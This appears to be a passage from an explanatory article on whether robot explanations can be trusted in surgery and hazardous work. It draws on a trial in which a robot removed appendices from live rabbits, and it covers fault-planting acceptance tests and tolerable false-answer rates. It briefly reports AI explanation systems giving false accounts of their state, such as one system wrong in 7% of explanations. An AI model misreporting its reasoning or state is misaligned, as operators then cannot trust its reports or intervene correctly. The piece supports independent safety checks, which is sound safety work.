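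A robot can also be wrong about which step it has reached. Yee, Oh and colleagues (*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, 2026) trained a robot to remove the appendix from live rabbits. The robot was supposed to recognise from video whether it was approaching the tissue, lifting it or cutting it. Its estimate agreed with the surgeon's judgement only 24.6% of the time, so the surgeon selected the step with a key instead. If the robot had announced its estimates, about three in four would have been wrong.

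Those estimates would also have affected its movements. In simulation, 81% of attempts reached the final stage without a safety violation when the system used the correct step, compared with 25% when it used estimates from a similar video-trained system.

### Protection that doesn't depend on an explanation

Many engineers would say that stops, barriers and force limits should protect people regardless of how the robot explains its plans. An explanation protects someone only if it is correct and the operator reads it, understands it and acts in time. If the operator takes 3 seconds to do this, an arm moving at 25 centimetres per second travels 75 centimetres. A force sensor that triggers a stop within 20 milliseconds doesn't depend on anyone watching, and the arm travels at most 5 millimetres before the stop begins.

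Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, supports this view. Adelard argues that human supervision works only if the operator can recognise when to intervene and can then reach a safe state. It also argues that explanations are appropriate only if they are correct and the operator can understand them, and that current "explainable" AI doesn't meet this standard. For fully autonomous systems, it favours external constraints, such as keeping a robot in an enclosed space. Its criticism of explanations applies better to neural networks than to the waste-store rover, which would look up the beliefs its agent used.

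Yee and colleagues' rabbit operations show what such protection can look like. Before the robot could cut with electric current, five conditions had to hold:

- the robot's request for current was strong enough;
- it made the request twice in a row;
- the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed;
- the system was armed;
- the operator's own safety switch allowed it.

The first two conditions filter out stray requests but wouldn't stop a robot that was consistently wrong. The others don't rely on the robot's judgement in the same way. The robot also had to abort if an instrument moved more than 5 millimetres from its entry point in the rabbit's body. While the robot was in control, the error never exceeded 0.84 millimetres.

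The robot completed three of the four operations. In the fourth, a separate program that enforced joint limits stopped an arm before any of the robot's commands affected the tissue, and the surgeon finished by hand. None of these protections required an explanation. However, the robot was in control for only about 66 seconds in total, so the trial shows little about how well the limits would contain a badly behaved robot.

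Limits also don't give operators all the information they need. A force limit won't stop a robot from gently clipping the wrong tube, but a surgeon who sees which tube the robot has chosen might. Stopping isn't always safe either, for example if the robot is holding a heavy load or a bleeding vessel. The operator then needs to know what the robot was doing in order to decide what to do next.

Explanations matter again when someone wants to restart the robot. With the fourth rabbit, the surgeon had handed over a robot arm in a position that left its joints little room to move. If the screen had shown only "stopped", the surgeon might have handed it over in the same position again. After an accident, investigators need to know both that the stop worked and why it was necessary.

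Explanations could also keep operators from stopping a robot unnecessarily. Adelard notes that an autonomous system may begin a good plan with actions so unusual that a person mistakes them for a failure. A short explanation could reassure the operator, but a false explanation could do the same, and people have followed robots that had already made obvious mistakes.

The two kinds of protection are compatible if engineers keep them separate. The software that writes explanations should not be able to raise a force limit, cancel a stop or restart the robot. An operator who reads a convincing reason for pressing harder should still have to follow the normal procedure for changing the limit. The stop should also have its own sensor where possible, because a fault in a shared camera could cause errors in the robot's actions, its explanation and the stop at the same time.

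### Acceptance tests with planted faults

Testers can check whether a robot's explanations are good enough for hazardous work by planting faults whose causes they know and seeing what the robot tells the operator. Someone other than the software's developers should plant the faults, because the developers might prepare the software for the faults they expect.

| Planted fault | What a correct answer includes | What the operator should do |
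|---|---|---|
| A shadow that looks like an obstacle | The camera detects an obstacle, but the distance sensor doesn't | Check the picture before changing the route |
| A drum in the wrong place on the map | The map and the distance sensor disagree | Refuse the route and correct the map |
| A blocked wheel and a weak battery | Both problems | Fix both before restarting |
| A gap in the sensor records | The cause is unknown | Keep the rover stopped and inspect it |
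| None | No fault found | Approve the route |

The fourth fault tests whether the robot reports that it has no answer. As in any test of supervision, testers also need cases where nothing is wrong, like the last one, and some false explanations. Finally, they should switch the explanation software off, or make it produce nonsense, and confirm that every stop and limit still works.

To teach SRT-H to recover from mistakes, the people recording demonstrations deliberately put the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp. Testers could create similar physical faults to check whether the robot describes the mistake correctly.

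Testers need to set the pass marks before the test, as Yee and colleagues did for their robot's movements. They allowed the robot to call for current wrongly at a rate of up to 0.05 and to miss a necessary call at a rate of up to 0.30. The measured rates were 0.019 and 0.032. For explanations, testers could set separate limits for false, missing and late answers.

Testers also need to run the whole system, with the robot moving and an operator making decisions, because scores on stored data can mislead. When Yee and colleagues retrained more of their robot's vision network, its average prediction error on recorded operations fell slightly, from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated attempts with a safety violation rose from 6% to 69%. An explanation system could likewise score better on stored data and still lead operators to worse decisions.

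### How many false answers are too many?

Even at a low error rate, false answers add up over many questions. The table assumes that an operator asks 20 questions per shift and that every answer has the same chance of being false. Its last column gives the number of correct answers in a row that testers would need to show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below the one listed.

| Rate of false answers | Expected in 1,000 queries | Chance of at least one per shift | Correct answers needed in a row |
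|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 70 | 77% | 42 |
| 1% | 10 | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2% | 2,995 |

HEXAR, the best of the systems tested on a home robot, included a false statement in 7% of its explanations. The tests in the last column also have to be independent, because asking about the same blocked wheel 299 times would show little about other faults.

Whether an explanation is false depends on the question it answers. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that SRT-H's first network chose the right next step 97% of the time, set the correction flag properly 95% of the time and chose the right correction 70% of the time. But if the robot announces "move right arm to the right" and then does so, it has described its movement truthfully, even if it should have moved left. The robot could still complete its operations because it got a new instruction every three seconds and could recover from a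 bad one, whereas a surgeon who approves a cut based on a wrong answer cannot undo the cut.

A low overall error rate can also hide frequent errors where accuracy matters most. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 queries are routine and 10 come during emergencies. If 0.5% of the routine answers and half of the emergency answers are false, about 10 answers are false in total, or 1%. The robot would pass a test that allowed 1% false answers, despite being unreliable in emergencies. Testers should therefore set a separate limit for each kind of situation.

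To choose the limit, a company can work backwards from the harm it is prepared to accept. The expected number of dangerous actions per year is

N × f × b × h,

where N is the number of queries per year, f is the share of answers that are false, b is the share of false answers that operators believe, and h is the share of those that lead to a dangerous action. Suppose there are 1,000 queries a year, operators believe 80% of false answers, and 5% of the believed ones lead to danger. The result is 40f. If the company will accept one dangerous action in ten years, or 0.1 a year, then f can be at most 0.25%. At HEXAR's 7%, it should expect 2.8 dangerous actions every year.

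If independent stops and force limits prevented nine out of ten of these actions, h would fall to 0.5% and the company could accept a false-answer rate of 2.5%. Testers would then need 119 correct answers in a row instead of 1,197, though they would also have to show that the stops work in the situations where the explanations fail.
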